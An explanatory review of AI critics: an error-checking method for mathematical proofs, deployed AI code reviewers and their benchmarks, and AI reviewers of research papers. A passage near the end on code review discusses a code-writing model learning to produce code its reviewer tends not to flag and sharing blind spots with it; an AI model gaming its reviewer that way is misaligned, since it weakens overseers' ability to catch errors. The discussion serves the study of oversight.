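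Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that voting levels off in practice. They chose the threshold that caught the most flawed proofs while rejecting at most 5% of sound ones. Increasing the number of gpt-oss-120b verdicts from 16 to 64 lowered the share of flawed proofs caught from 41.4% to 39.7% on one benchmark and left it at 35.6% on another.

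Their aim is to help experts who must read every proof the critic accepts. In difficult research, sound proofs are rare, so rejecting one is costly. The researchers therefore set a limit on the false-alarm rate and maximise the catch rate within it. They count sound proofs as positive, so their true negative rate (TNR) is the catch rate and their false negative rate (FNR) is the false-alarm rate. If a share s of the proofs is sound, the number an expert must read for each sound one found is

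1 + (1 − s)(1 − C) / (s(1 − F))

Their method, OSVERIFY, uses one model call to suggest errors and others to check them:

1. A model splits the proof in two at a suitable point, then splits each half again, unless a piece is too small to divide. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.
2. The proposer examines each piece with the full proof as context and lists possible errors. A program merges identical complaints.
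3. The validator reads the problem, the full proof and one complaint. It marks the complaint as substantial, minor or not real. Substantial complaints are grounds for rejection, minor ones are roughly nitpicks, and those marked not real are hallucinated flaws. The validator repeats this 16 times for each complaint.
4. Each complaint's score is the share of the 16 checks that marked it substantial. The proof's score is the maximum over all its complaints, or zero if it has none. OSVERIFY rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

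Nie and colleagues tested only proofs, but the flawed `n_lists` function can illustrate their method. Suppose the shared list is rated a substantial error in 15 of 16 checks, the imaginary crash at zero in 2, and the vague name in none. The function's score is 15/16. The corrected version might draw the same two bad complaints but would score only 2/16. A critic that always complained about the crash would reject both versions every time, so voting on its verdicts could not tell them apart.

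Taking the maximum score across complaints preserves the pessimistic principle that one real error is enough to reject a proof. But each additional complaint is another chance for the validator to wrongly give a sound proof a high error score, so a proposer that raises more complaints needs a more reliable validator.

The method assumes that checking a suggested error is easier than judging a whole proof. A comparison supports this, with gpt-oss-120b reaching an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when checking individual suggested errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, and 0.5 is chance. However, the two tests used different items, and GPT-6 Astra supplied the correct labels for the suggested errors.

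### Results at a 5% false-alarm limit

The researchers deliberately used models that could not reliably solve the problems themselves. Besides Hard2Verify, they used Putnam100, which contains proofs for the Putnam competition, and FirstProof-Eval, which contains attempts at research questions. These are the catch rates with gpt-oss-120b and a false-alarm limit of 5%:

| Benchmark | Flawed / sound proofs | Voting, 16 verdicts | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY, trained validator |
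|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVERIFY also beat voting when GPT-5 mini performed every step, by 25 points on Putnam100, 3 on Hard2Verify and 17 on FirstProof-Eval. If 1 in 100 research proofs were sound, then at the FirstProof-Eval rates in the table, an expert would have to read about 68 proofs to find a sound one with voting, 45 with OSVERIFY and 40 with the trained validator.

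Pessimistic aggregation did badly under these strict limits. With 16 verdicts from either model, it rejected more than 10% of the sound proofs on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. But on Hard2Verify, GPT-5 mini caught 83% of flawed proofs this way without rejecting any sound ones.

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the results, which makes all the catch rates somewhat optimistic. The false-alarm rate was also measured on very few sound proofs. On Hard2Verify and FirstProof-Eval, the 5% limit allows the critic to reject only one sound proof. Rejecting 1 of 35 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%.

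The researchers ran one fairer test, in which they set the threshold using 100 other sound Putnam proofs and then applied it to Putnam100. They left enough margin to be 90% confident of meeting the limit. OSVERIFY with the untrained validator caught 45 of the 58 flawed proofs and rejected 2 of the 50 sound ones. Voting caught none, because at least two of the sound proofs used to set the threshold had received 16 rejections out of 16, so even requiring a unanimous vote couldn't meet the limit with that confidence. With a limit of 10%, OSVERIFY caught 47 flawed proofs and voting caught 17. OSVERIFY's advantage therefore doesn't depend on choosing the threshold afterwards, at least when the new proofs resemble those used to set it.

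Whether a flaw counts as minor or substantial also depends on instructions written for each benchmark. For Hard2Verify, the validator treats a missing nontrivial argument as substantial. For FirstProof-Eval, it accepts an expert's sketch unless it finds a specific reason the argument fails. Voting used the same instructions, so the comparison is fair, but someone using OSVERIFY on new material would have to decide what its readers consider a real flaw.

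### Training the validator

Nie and colleagues trained the validator with GRPO on 1,687 complaints. They counted any complaint about a sound proof as insubstantial. For flawed proofs, an untrained validator with the reference solution checked each complaint five times, and they kept the complaints it rated substantial at least three times. They also removed complaints that the untrained validator always judged correctly without the reference solution.

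During training, the validator judges each complaint eight times and receives a reward of 1 for each correct judgement and 0 otherwise. If the proof is sound, both "minor" and "not real" count as correct. Training therefore teaches the validator which complaints justify rejection, but not how to tell minor flaws from hallucinated ones.

Checking the complaints about flawed proofs before training raised the catch rate at the 5% limit by 4.8 points on Putnam100, 2.3 on FirstProof-Eval and 0.6 on Hard2Verify.

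The large gain on Putnam100 may not come entirely from better mathematical judgement. The benchmark's sound proofs are official solutions, while AI models wrote the flawed ones. The training data included other Putnam proofs, so the validator could have learned to trust the style of official solutions. The 4-point gain on FirstProof-Eval, whose problems were not in the training data, is probably a better guide to the gain on unfamiliar problems.

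Training did not help on Hard2Verify because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors the proposer found. Better results there require a proposer that finds more of the errors. Adding OSVERIFY's validator to another system, which rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each one, raised that system's catch rate at the 5% limit from 89.6% to 94.4%. The higher rate is about 10 points above what OSVERIFY achieved with its own proposer.

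### Where extra compute stops helping

Someone using OSVERIFY can spend more compute on searching for errors or on checking them, while voting offers only more verdicts. Each levels off at a different point:

| Extra compute | Where it levels off |
|---|---|
| More verdicts on the whole proof | Mostly within the first few dozen, with little or no gain from 16 to 64 at the 5% limit |
| Finer search | Mostly after two rounds of splitting |
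| More checks per complaint | After relatively few checks at a 10% false-alarm limit, but later at stricter limits |

The best use of compute therefore depends on how many false alarms the reader can tolerate. On FirstProof-Eval, with no false alarms allowed, going from 10 to 30 checks per complaint raised the catch rate from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b and from 13.6% to 52.3% with GPT-5 mini. With no false alarms allowed, the sound proof with the highest score sets the threshold, so a few unlucky checks of one complaint can sharply lower the catch rate. More checks make this less likely. Because the threshold depends on one proof, these figures also vary a lot between samples.

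Finer search can help more on longer proofs, such as the FirstProof-Eval solutions, because they can be divided further. Many Putnam100 proofs were too short to split twice.

OSVERIFY uses far more tokens than a single verdict, so Nie and colleagues also compared the methods with equal token budgets. On Putnam100, with about 128,000 tokens per proof and a 5% limit, voting caught 41.4% of flawed proofs, OSVERIFY caught 86.2%, and the version with a trained validator caught 94.8%. For each budget, the researchers picked the settings that worked best on the test proofs, and OSVERIFY had more settings to try. This may explain some of the 45-point gap between voting and OSVERIFY, but hardly most of it.

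OSVERIFY could also use fewer tokens. On Hard2Verify, it used an estimated 187,000 tokens per proof: 52,000 to decide where to split it, 44,000 to look for errors and 92,000 to check them. Cutting the proof in half automatically, as progressive verification does, would avoid most of the tokens spent on deciding where to split, though it might separate steps that belong together.

### OSVERIFY on new mathematics

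Nie and colleagues then ran OSVERIFY with frontier commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which presents a solution to a central problem in its area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after corrections, so the critiques were more useful than a bare rejection. The researchers do not say how many false or trivial complaints OSVERIFY made about the same papers, so its precision on this kind of work is unknown.

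Together, OSVERIFY and an AI agent that solves mathematical problems proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that links number theory with geometry. Experts confirmed the proofs. No comparison was run without OSVERIFY, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed.

OSVERIFY found a mistake in a draft of a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. People had missed the mistake, and so had 12 rounds of review using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. Shurui Liu, who helped develop OSVERIFY, is also an author of that paper.

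## Setting the threshold in deployed code review

When a critic reviews code at a software company, an engineer has to read every complaint it posts and decide whether to believe it. OpenAI's Codex reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, comments on pull requests, the changes that programmers submit before merging them into shared code. OpenAI asks whether each complaint is worth the engineer's time, whereas OSVERIFY's users set a limit on false alarms in advance.

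### What a complaint is worth

OpenAI wants the reviewer to post the complaints that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The reader pays the cost of checking whether or not the complaint is right. Here are two of the complaints about `n_lists`, with invented costs in minutes of an engineer's time:

| Complaint | P(correct) | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Expected value |
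|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All n entries are the same list | 60% | 120 | 5 | 15 | 72 − 5 − 6 = 61 |
| The name is not very descriptive | 95% | 2 | 3 | 15 | 1.9 − 3 − 0.75 = −1.85 |

The first complaint is worth posting and the second is not, although the critic is much surer of the second. To find the break-even probability, let S be the cost saved, V the cost of checking and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected value pS − V − (1 − p)A is zero when

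p = (V + A) / (S + A)

For the shared list, this is 20/135, or about 15%. For the name, it is 18/17, which is more than 100%, so the complaint isn't worth posting even if it is certainly true. The same goes for any complaint that takes more effort to check than it saves, which is a reasonable definition of a nitpick. OpenAI's example is a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

Checking can take much longer than five minutes. In a talk about the project, Trębacz recalled thinking a Codex comment was wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. If checking the shared list took an hour, the break-even probability would rise to 75/135, or about 56%.

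A false alarm can also do more harm than wasting time. A reader of LWN, a Linux news site, commented that people usually assume developers will do nothing about a false complaint, when they might respond by adding a bug. False alarms also make engineers less willing to read the next complaint. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for trust, arguing that people will bypass a noisy reviewer. They give no values for the costs in the formula and call their chosen balance "an opinionated guess".

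The break-even probability is the lowest chance of being right at which a complaint is still worth posting, while precision is the share of all posted complaints that are right. A reviewer whose complaints are right half the time could therefore still be worth having if the bugs are expensive and the complaints are quick to check.

### Context, training and instructions

OpenAI had experienced software engineers rate reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With a default prompt and only the diff (the lines added and removed), GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code. OpenAI describes repository access and code execution together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

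With access to the repository, a critic reviewing `n_lists` can check whether any other code edits the lists, which determines whether the shared list does any harm. A critic that can run code can call the function with n set to 0 and find that the supposed crash doesn't happen. Neither repository access nor running code will show what the developer intended if nobody wrote it down.

Dedicated training then made the comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. GPT-5-Codex, the trained model, reserved its comments for more serious issues. The raters' judgements are uncertain, because Trębacz says even experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain.

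CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported that in its own comparison GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments than GPT-5, with about 35% higher precision. Multiplying 0.68 by 1.35 gives 0.92, so the number of correct comments fell by only about 8%. For example, if GPT-5 made 100 comments and half were correct, GPT-5-Codex would make about 46 correct comments and 22 incorrect ones.

Unlike context and training, instructions trade precision against the catch rate. OpenAI tested a range of prompts. A request for only the most critical and certain problems gave high precision and a low catch rate, while a request for as many findings as possible gave the reverse. Developers can set their own balance in AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for AI agents working on a project. OpenAI's product documentation, *Codex code review in GitHub*, describes reviews that focus on serious issues and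 follow this guidance.

A prompt that asks only for important findings can make a model leave out real bugs it could have reported. In tests by Yang and colleagues, asking for a comprehensive list instead barely raised Claude Opus 5's catch rate but helped GPT-5.6 Sol more. On bugs that people had caught before merging, Sol's comments per change rose from 2.7 to 3.9, and the share of bugs named in its first five comments rose from 65.6% to 71.3%. Models put 89% of the bugs they found in their first three comments, so a developer could ask for a long list and show engineers only the top few items. How much effort it would take to read the longer lists in full is unknown.

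Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven specialised reviewers, whose prompts include a list of things not to flag. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A coordinating model then removes duplicates, nitpicks and speculative complaints. Cloudflare reports that this left about 1.2 findings per review across 131,246 reviews in one month.

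Cloudflare also uses a higher threshold for blocking a change than for commenting on it. A critical finding stops a merge, but a single warning doesn't. This fits OpenAI's formula, since wrongly blocking an urgent fix does far more harm than posting an unnecessary comment.

### A more sensitive critic for training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade code while training the models that write it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these graders should differ from the reviewer that people see. A training grader should catch as many errors as possible, even if it is over-sensitive, because no engineer has to read its complaints. If checking the shared-list complaint took no time and a false alarm were as bad as losing one minute, the break-even probability would fall from 15% to 1/121, or less than 1%.

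The grader can also have information that a deployed reviewer lacks, such as extra task details, so it can enforce the instructions strictly without guessing what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer often has an incomplete specification and must avoid assuming too much about the developer's intentions.

Using one critic for both jobs could make it worse at each. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard to score well with a grader may write overly cautious or stylised code. For example, a grader that flagged every function that didn't check for n = 0 would teach the generator to add that check everywhere. An over-sensitive grader is therefore acceptable only if its mistakes don't follow a pattern the generator can learn.

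### What authors do with the comments

OpenAI reports that its Codex reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues also report that more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive.

A code change made after a complaint is an imperfect sign that the complaint was right. An author may agree with a complaint but leave the problem for later, or decide that it isn't worth fixing. An author may also make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong complaint, especially when an AI agent can do it in seconds. OpenAI says that Codex often helps with these changes within the company.

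These possibilities leave a wide range for precision. If authors act on a share a of correct complaints and a share b of incorrect ones, then

precision = (share of complaints followed by a change − b) / (a − b)

The 53% figure is consistent with all of these invented cases:

| Correct complaints acted on | Incorrect complaints acted on | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 87% |
| 80% | 10% | 61% |
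| 90% | 30% | 38% |

The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on code written by Codex, or people may put less effort into improving code they didn't write.

In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, a post from the coding company Cursor, Zhao treats every reported bug that developers left unresolved as a false positive. The post says that developers resolved 52% of the bugs Cursor's reviewer reported in July 2025, "indicating the rest were false positives". It puts the current resolution rate at 78% for Cursor's reviewer and 45% for Codex.

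In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between the two products. Their benchmark uses public pull requests that commercial products reviewed. A language model extracts each product's suggestions, lists the problems the developers later fixed, and matches the suggestions to the fixes. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and the catch rate is the share of fixed problems that the product had pointed out.

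| Reviewer | Precision | Share of fixed problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% |
| Greptile | 72.8% | 37.4% |
| Cursor | 68.5% | 34.5% |
| Codex | 67.4% | 33.7% |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% |

More than half of the pull requests in the data showed no human activity after the AI review. Zhang and colleagues excluded these because the comments may have gone unread. If Cursor counted those comments as unresolved, that could explain much of the 33-point lead it reported over Codex. The two analyses may also cover different months and weight comments differently.

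The figures fit OpenAI's choice of fewer, more reliable comments, since Codex is more precise than CodeRabbit but catches less. Cubic beats Codex on both measures, so Codex's precision doesn't fully explain its low catch rate. But each product reviewed different projects, which makes small differences unreliable. The benchmark comes from Martian, an AI company, and two of its authors work for Greptile and Augment, whose review tools it tests.

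Zhang and colleagues had experts assess 150 comments from 11 products to check whether developers' actions reflect the quality of comments. The experts judged that 91 comments identified real issues, 25 were only partly accurate, and 34 were inaccurate. Products whose comments the experts considered more accurate also tended to have higher precision in the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Developers' actions are therefore useful for roughly ranking products, but the benchmark's precision percentages are not accuracy rates.

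### Other companies' own figures

The figures that companies publish about their own reviewers depend heavily on what the companies count. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers at the company marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That percentage leaves out any false findings that engineers ignored without marking. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, experts judged only 11 of 18 comments from a Claude reviewer to be about real issues, though that reviewer may have been an earlier product.

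Anthropic's system found something to report in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system. This increase doesn't show how many bugs the reviews caught or missed.

Cloudflare instead highlights that its engineers used an emergency override, which forces approval whatever the AI found, on only 0.6% of proposed changes. This is good evidence that the system rarely obstructs engineers, but we can infer little from it about false complaints, because most findings don't block a merge and an engineer can dismiss one by replying "won't fix".

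Wang and Smith (2026) report in *The Verification Stack* that the AI reviewer used by OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, is approaching the precision of the company's human reviewers. They measure precision as the share of suggestions that end up in the merged code, but they count a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise. If developers adopted 40% of the suggestions on each of five pull requests and the reviewer made no suggestions on another five, its average precision would be 70%.

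Their measure of recall has a similar problem. It is the share of adopted suggestions that came from the AI reviewer instead of a person. The AI usually comments first, so if people stop repeating its points, its recall rises even though it hasn't found any more bugs. Wang and Smith also report that the average time to merge a pull request fell by 58% after OpenHands introduced the reviewer, though other changes over the same period could have contributed.

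### Benchmarks with known issues

A company can't measure missed bugs from developers' responses alone. DeepSource, itself a vendor, surveyed the benchmarks that vendors had published by February 2026 in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* and found a conflict of interest. Several later benchmarks come from groups that aren't ranking their own product against competitors, although some of these groups still have a stake in the field.

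*Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes 59 tasks based on problems that trusted reviewers had raised at LangChain, a company developing its own code reviewer. One problem was a database query that could delete a customer's data without checking which customer owned it. The strongest models, given only basic instructions, found about 30% of the known problems. A judge model also checked every other complaint against the code, so a model could get credit for a real bug that the human reviewers had missed. Most complaints were valid, so missed problems were the larger weakness.

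GPT-5.6 Luna did much better with high reasoning effort and a prompt telling it to trace how the rest of the system depended on the changed code. Still unable to run code, it reached an F1 score of 0.32 on 20 of the tasks, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored with their original instructions.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into a Python project. The best reviewers caught about 33% of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, caught only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were judged useful. A team that looked only at whether comments were useful could therefore choose a reviewer that misses more than 90% of known bugs.

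The usefulness rate counts constructive suggestions about style, so it doesn't separate serious defects from nitpicks. It also depends on who judges. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments, pairwise agreement ranged from 48% to 75%. Comparisons by the same judge are more reliable. In these, having a model critique and revise its own review raised both the catch rate and the usefulness rate for all four models tested, though the gain in catch rate was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four without revision.

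CodeReviewBench also includes a smaller test in which every product reviews the same 50 pull requests. The median commercial product caught 46.7% of the 136 issues that experts had listed, with a precision of 44.5%. The true precision is probably higher, because the list is incomplete. It omits 41 concerns that were each raised independently by three or more products.

| Benchmark | Source of the known problems | Catch rate | Treatment of other complaints |
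|---|---|---|---|
| ReviewBench | Human reviewers at LangChain | About 30% (best) | Correct if the code supports them |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Bugs later fixed in Python projects | About 33% (best) | Useful if constructive, including on style |
| CodeReviewBench, 50 shared pull requests | A list compiled by experts | 47% (median product) | False |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs people found before or after merging | 72% in the first five comments (best) | Not counted |

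The catch rates differ partly because the studies tested different models on different bugs. Yang and colleagues' best result came from Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model in CR-Bench-v2. Many of ReviewBench's problems depend on rules specific to LangChain's code. Yang and colleagues found a similar difficulty at a large company, where reviewers' catch rates were as much as 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects. Bugs in the company's code were less often visible in the changed lines.

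### Trusting a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues consider over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz says some people have started treating the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe. The catch rates above are too low to justify that. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and a reviewer flags a third of those and 5% of the sound changes. It then passes 67 flawed changes and 855 sound ones, so about 7% of the changes it passes are flawed, compared with 10% before the review. If it caught 72% of the flawed changes, about 3% of the changes it passed would be flawed.

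A stricter threshold makes complaints more reliable but a clean review less informative, because the reviewer leaves more real bugs unreported. Engineers may not notice this, because if nearly every complaint they see is right, they could easily conclude that the reviewer would have flagged any problem.

AI reviews can also change what people look for. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more low-severity issues, but not more high-severity ones, and didn't save them time. People who review the code themselves still find bugs that the AI misses. In Yang and colleagues' own data, the best model caught 71.9% of the bugs, and adding the human reviewers' findings raised this to 82.1%.

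Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. If that model gets a library's behavior wrong, it may write a bug and then approve it for the same reason. The generator might also learn to write code that the reviewer tends not to flag. To monitor this, Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer raises issues that authors act on in Codex-written code and in human-written code. They found the reviewer similarly effective on both and concluded that sharing a model had not meaningfully weakened oversight.

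That comparison can't rule out shared blind spots, because when the generator and reviewer both miss a bug, the reviewer makes no comment for the author to accept or reject. Acceptance could stay near 50% while the number of missed bugs grew. OpenAI's test on known bugs, described earlier, can't reveal shared blind spots either, because another OpenAI model had found those bugs. Trębacz and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later. Later bug fixes are a better measure of missed bugs, although better code generation could also reduce them.

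Using a reviewer from another company might help, but the evidence is weak. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol combine three of its own reviews, its first five comments named 68.0% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 53.6% of those found afterwards. Combining reviews from Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 66.8% and 52.8%. Sol decided which findings to keep in both cases, so it may have discarded bugs that only the other models noticed. The experiment also didn't compare code written by each model. A direct test would have each company's reviewer check code from both companies' generators for bugs already found by people or through failures in use.

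## Critics of research papers and the people who read them

A research paper has no test suite, and nobody has a full list of its errors. Researchers can still estimate a critic's precision by having experts or the paper's authors judge each complaint. They can't measure the catch rate this way, because judging complaints doesn't reveal the errors the critic missed. To measure it, they need papers with known errors, which usually means planting some.

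### Searching published papers for errors

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *To Err Is Human*. They built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR (another large machine learning conference) and the journal TMLR. One model call lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number that disagrees with a table. A second call checks each complaint and removes false ones. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and found at least one in 99.2% of papers.

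To estimate precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 complaints about 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes (27% of all complaints) substantive, meaning that they could change a result or seriously confuse a reader, and the other 177 minor. The sample included only papers in which the checker had reported something potentially substantive, so precision on other papers could differ.

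To measure the catch rate, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. Combining the two rates gives an estimate of about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 real mistakes in the average paper, if planted mistakes are as easy to find as real ones.

Many of the false complaints came from converting PDFs to text. In one paper the conversion dropped a square root, so the checker flagged a formula that was correct in the PDF. In another it misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". The checker also flagged a paper's use of Z for a quantity usually written with another letter, even though the paper had defined it. Readers can often dismiss such complaints quickly by looking at the original.

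The checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the fixes were right. The paper's abstract gives this as a success rate of 75.8%, which leaves out the 33 mistakes for which the checker proposed no fix. It proposed correct fixes for 65% of all 240 mistakes.

A verdict on a whole paper is much less useful than a list of complaints. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models each reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they were given from eight journals, and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, did so for almost every article. These verdicts may be true, if nearly every paper contains some mistake, but they don't help an editor decide which papers to investigate. The share of articles with reported errors also depended far more on the model than on the journal.

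### What planted errors can measure

Catch rates on planted errors vary widely between systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so they missed different errors. The seven that no system caught were all deletions of information from a paper. The study didn't measure false complaints, which would also add up if someone pooled the systems' output.

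The models tested in *FLAWS* (2025) did worse on papers from outside machine learning. None of them identified more than half of the planted errors, even with ten guesses per paper.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives an example of a planted error that changes "a 2.25× speed-up" in a paper's introduction to "a 2.5× speed-up" but leaves the correct figure in the results. A critic can catch this by comparing the two passages. One real mistake that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed was a claim that a dataset contained 30 million word pairs, when it had about 0.3 million. Catching that took outside knowledge of the dataset.

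### Revising complaints before adding more

Searching harder for errors also produces more unsupported complaints. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately in AI-written reviews of AI papers. It defines a complaint as major if resolving it could change a main claim of the reviewed paper, the interpretation of a central result, or the credibility of the main evaluation.

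- **Major omission:** the review lacks a valid major complaint that a separate search finds, or leaves a major question unresolved.
- **Major overcritique:** the review contains a major complaint that the judges would remove or substantially narrow.

Each measure is a yes or no for the whole paper, so one unsupported allegation counts the same as five. Neither measure counts nitpicks.

E3, an existing system that searches broadly for problems in papers, made about 17.3 complaints per paper, of which 16.6 were never confirmed, narrowed or rejected. An earlier revision method changed none of E3's initial complaints across 320 papers, because it returned only to complaints that already had a provisional ruling.

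Their own system, EquiReview-R, starts by revising the existing review:

1. For each unresolved complaint, it records the alleged problem, its location, the strongest evidence on each side, and what would settle the matter.
2. It then rules on the complaint. Supported complaints stay, and complaints that go beyond the evidence stay in a narrower form. Refuted, duplicate and already answered complaints leave the review, but the system keeps a record of them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the complaint remains unresolved, and the system can't hide it if it is serious.
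3. The system freezes the revised review and searches for missing problems in two ways. One search reads only the paper, so the existing complaints can't influence it. The other also reads the review and looks for aspects of the paper that it doesn't cover.
4. It adds the valid new complaints and merges duplicates.
5. It decides whether to stop, continue searching, or defer to a person who has the missing evidence or expertise.

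Suppose a review alleges that the researchers used test data to choose their model. EquiReview-R looks for the passage that describes how they chose it. If the passage shows that they used separate data, the system removes the complaint. If the paper doesn't explain the choice, the system can narrow the complaint to one about unclear reporting.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 271 new papers. They also ran a control that repeated E3's search, using about as many model calls and output tokens as EquiReview-R.

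| System | Model calls per paper | Papers with a major omission | Papers with major overcritique | Complaints per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| E3 with matched compute | 23.7 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

Compared with E3, EquiReview-R lowered major overcritique by 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 11.6) without increasing omissions. Tripling E3's model calls mostly made its reviews longer. Removing the revision step from EquiReview-R raised overcritique to 14.2%, so most of the improvement came from revising complaints.

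A further test used pairs of nearly identical papers, one with an inserted problem and one without. EquiReview-R caught 95.8% of the problems and made false complaints about 3.3% of the clean versions. The control with matched compute caught 96.7% but made false complaints about 10.8%. The ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate was about 29 for EquiReview-R and 9 for the control. Both systems caught almost all the problems, so the problems were probably fairly easy to find.

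The main weakness is that GPT-5.6 models judged the complaints, with no human experts involved. Two models served as judges, and a third settled their disagreements, which affected 30% of items. The judges agreed less about whether a complaint was major than about whether it was valid. Models from one family may make the same mistakes about what a paper needs, just as the judges of olympiad proofs shared a blind spot. The comparison with matched compute is still useful because the same judges assessed both systems without being told which had written each complaint.

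### AI reviews at a real conference

The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave every paper in its full review phase an AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day for less than $1 each. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft before submitting it. The AI reviews included no scores or acceptance recommendations.

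Authors and reviewers then rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 points worse for containing technical errors of their own. The survey was voluntary, and its 5,834 responses measure opinions, not whether the complaints were right.

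Scientists who judged individual criticisms noticed a similar weakness in AI reviewers, which were too critical about minor points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature and its sister journals. The AI reviewers did raise problems that the human reviewers had missed.

In a survey of AAAI reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% of respondents said the AI review had found problems that a person would have had difficulty catching, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Some of those problems may have been too small to matter, and some reviewers may have ignored good criticism, but the survey results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

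### Do critiques make people better judges?

In some experiments, people judge answers better with a model's help, but mostly when the model is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which GPT-5 mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

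Wen and colleagues tested critiques more directly, with an older and weaker model. People who read Qwen2.5-7B's answers to school mathematics questions reached the right answer 53.1% of the time. When they also read the model's critiques of those answers, they were right 56.3% of the time, a small gain of about three percentage points. The critiques were right only about 48% of the time, so people weren't simply copying them.

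Help with checking an answer can also have no effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They could research each question online for about 20 minutes. Half the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate. Experts had confirmed that for every wrong answer, at least one item on the list was likely to lead towards the truth.

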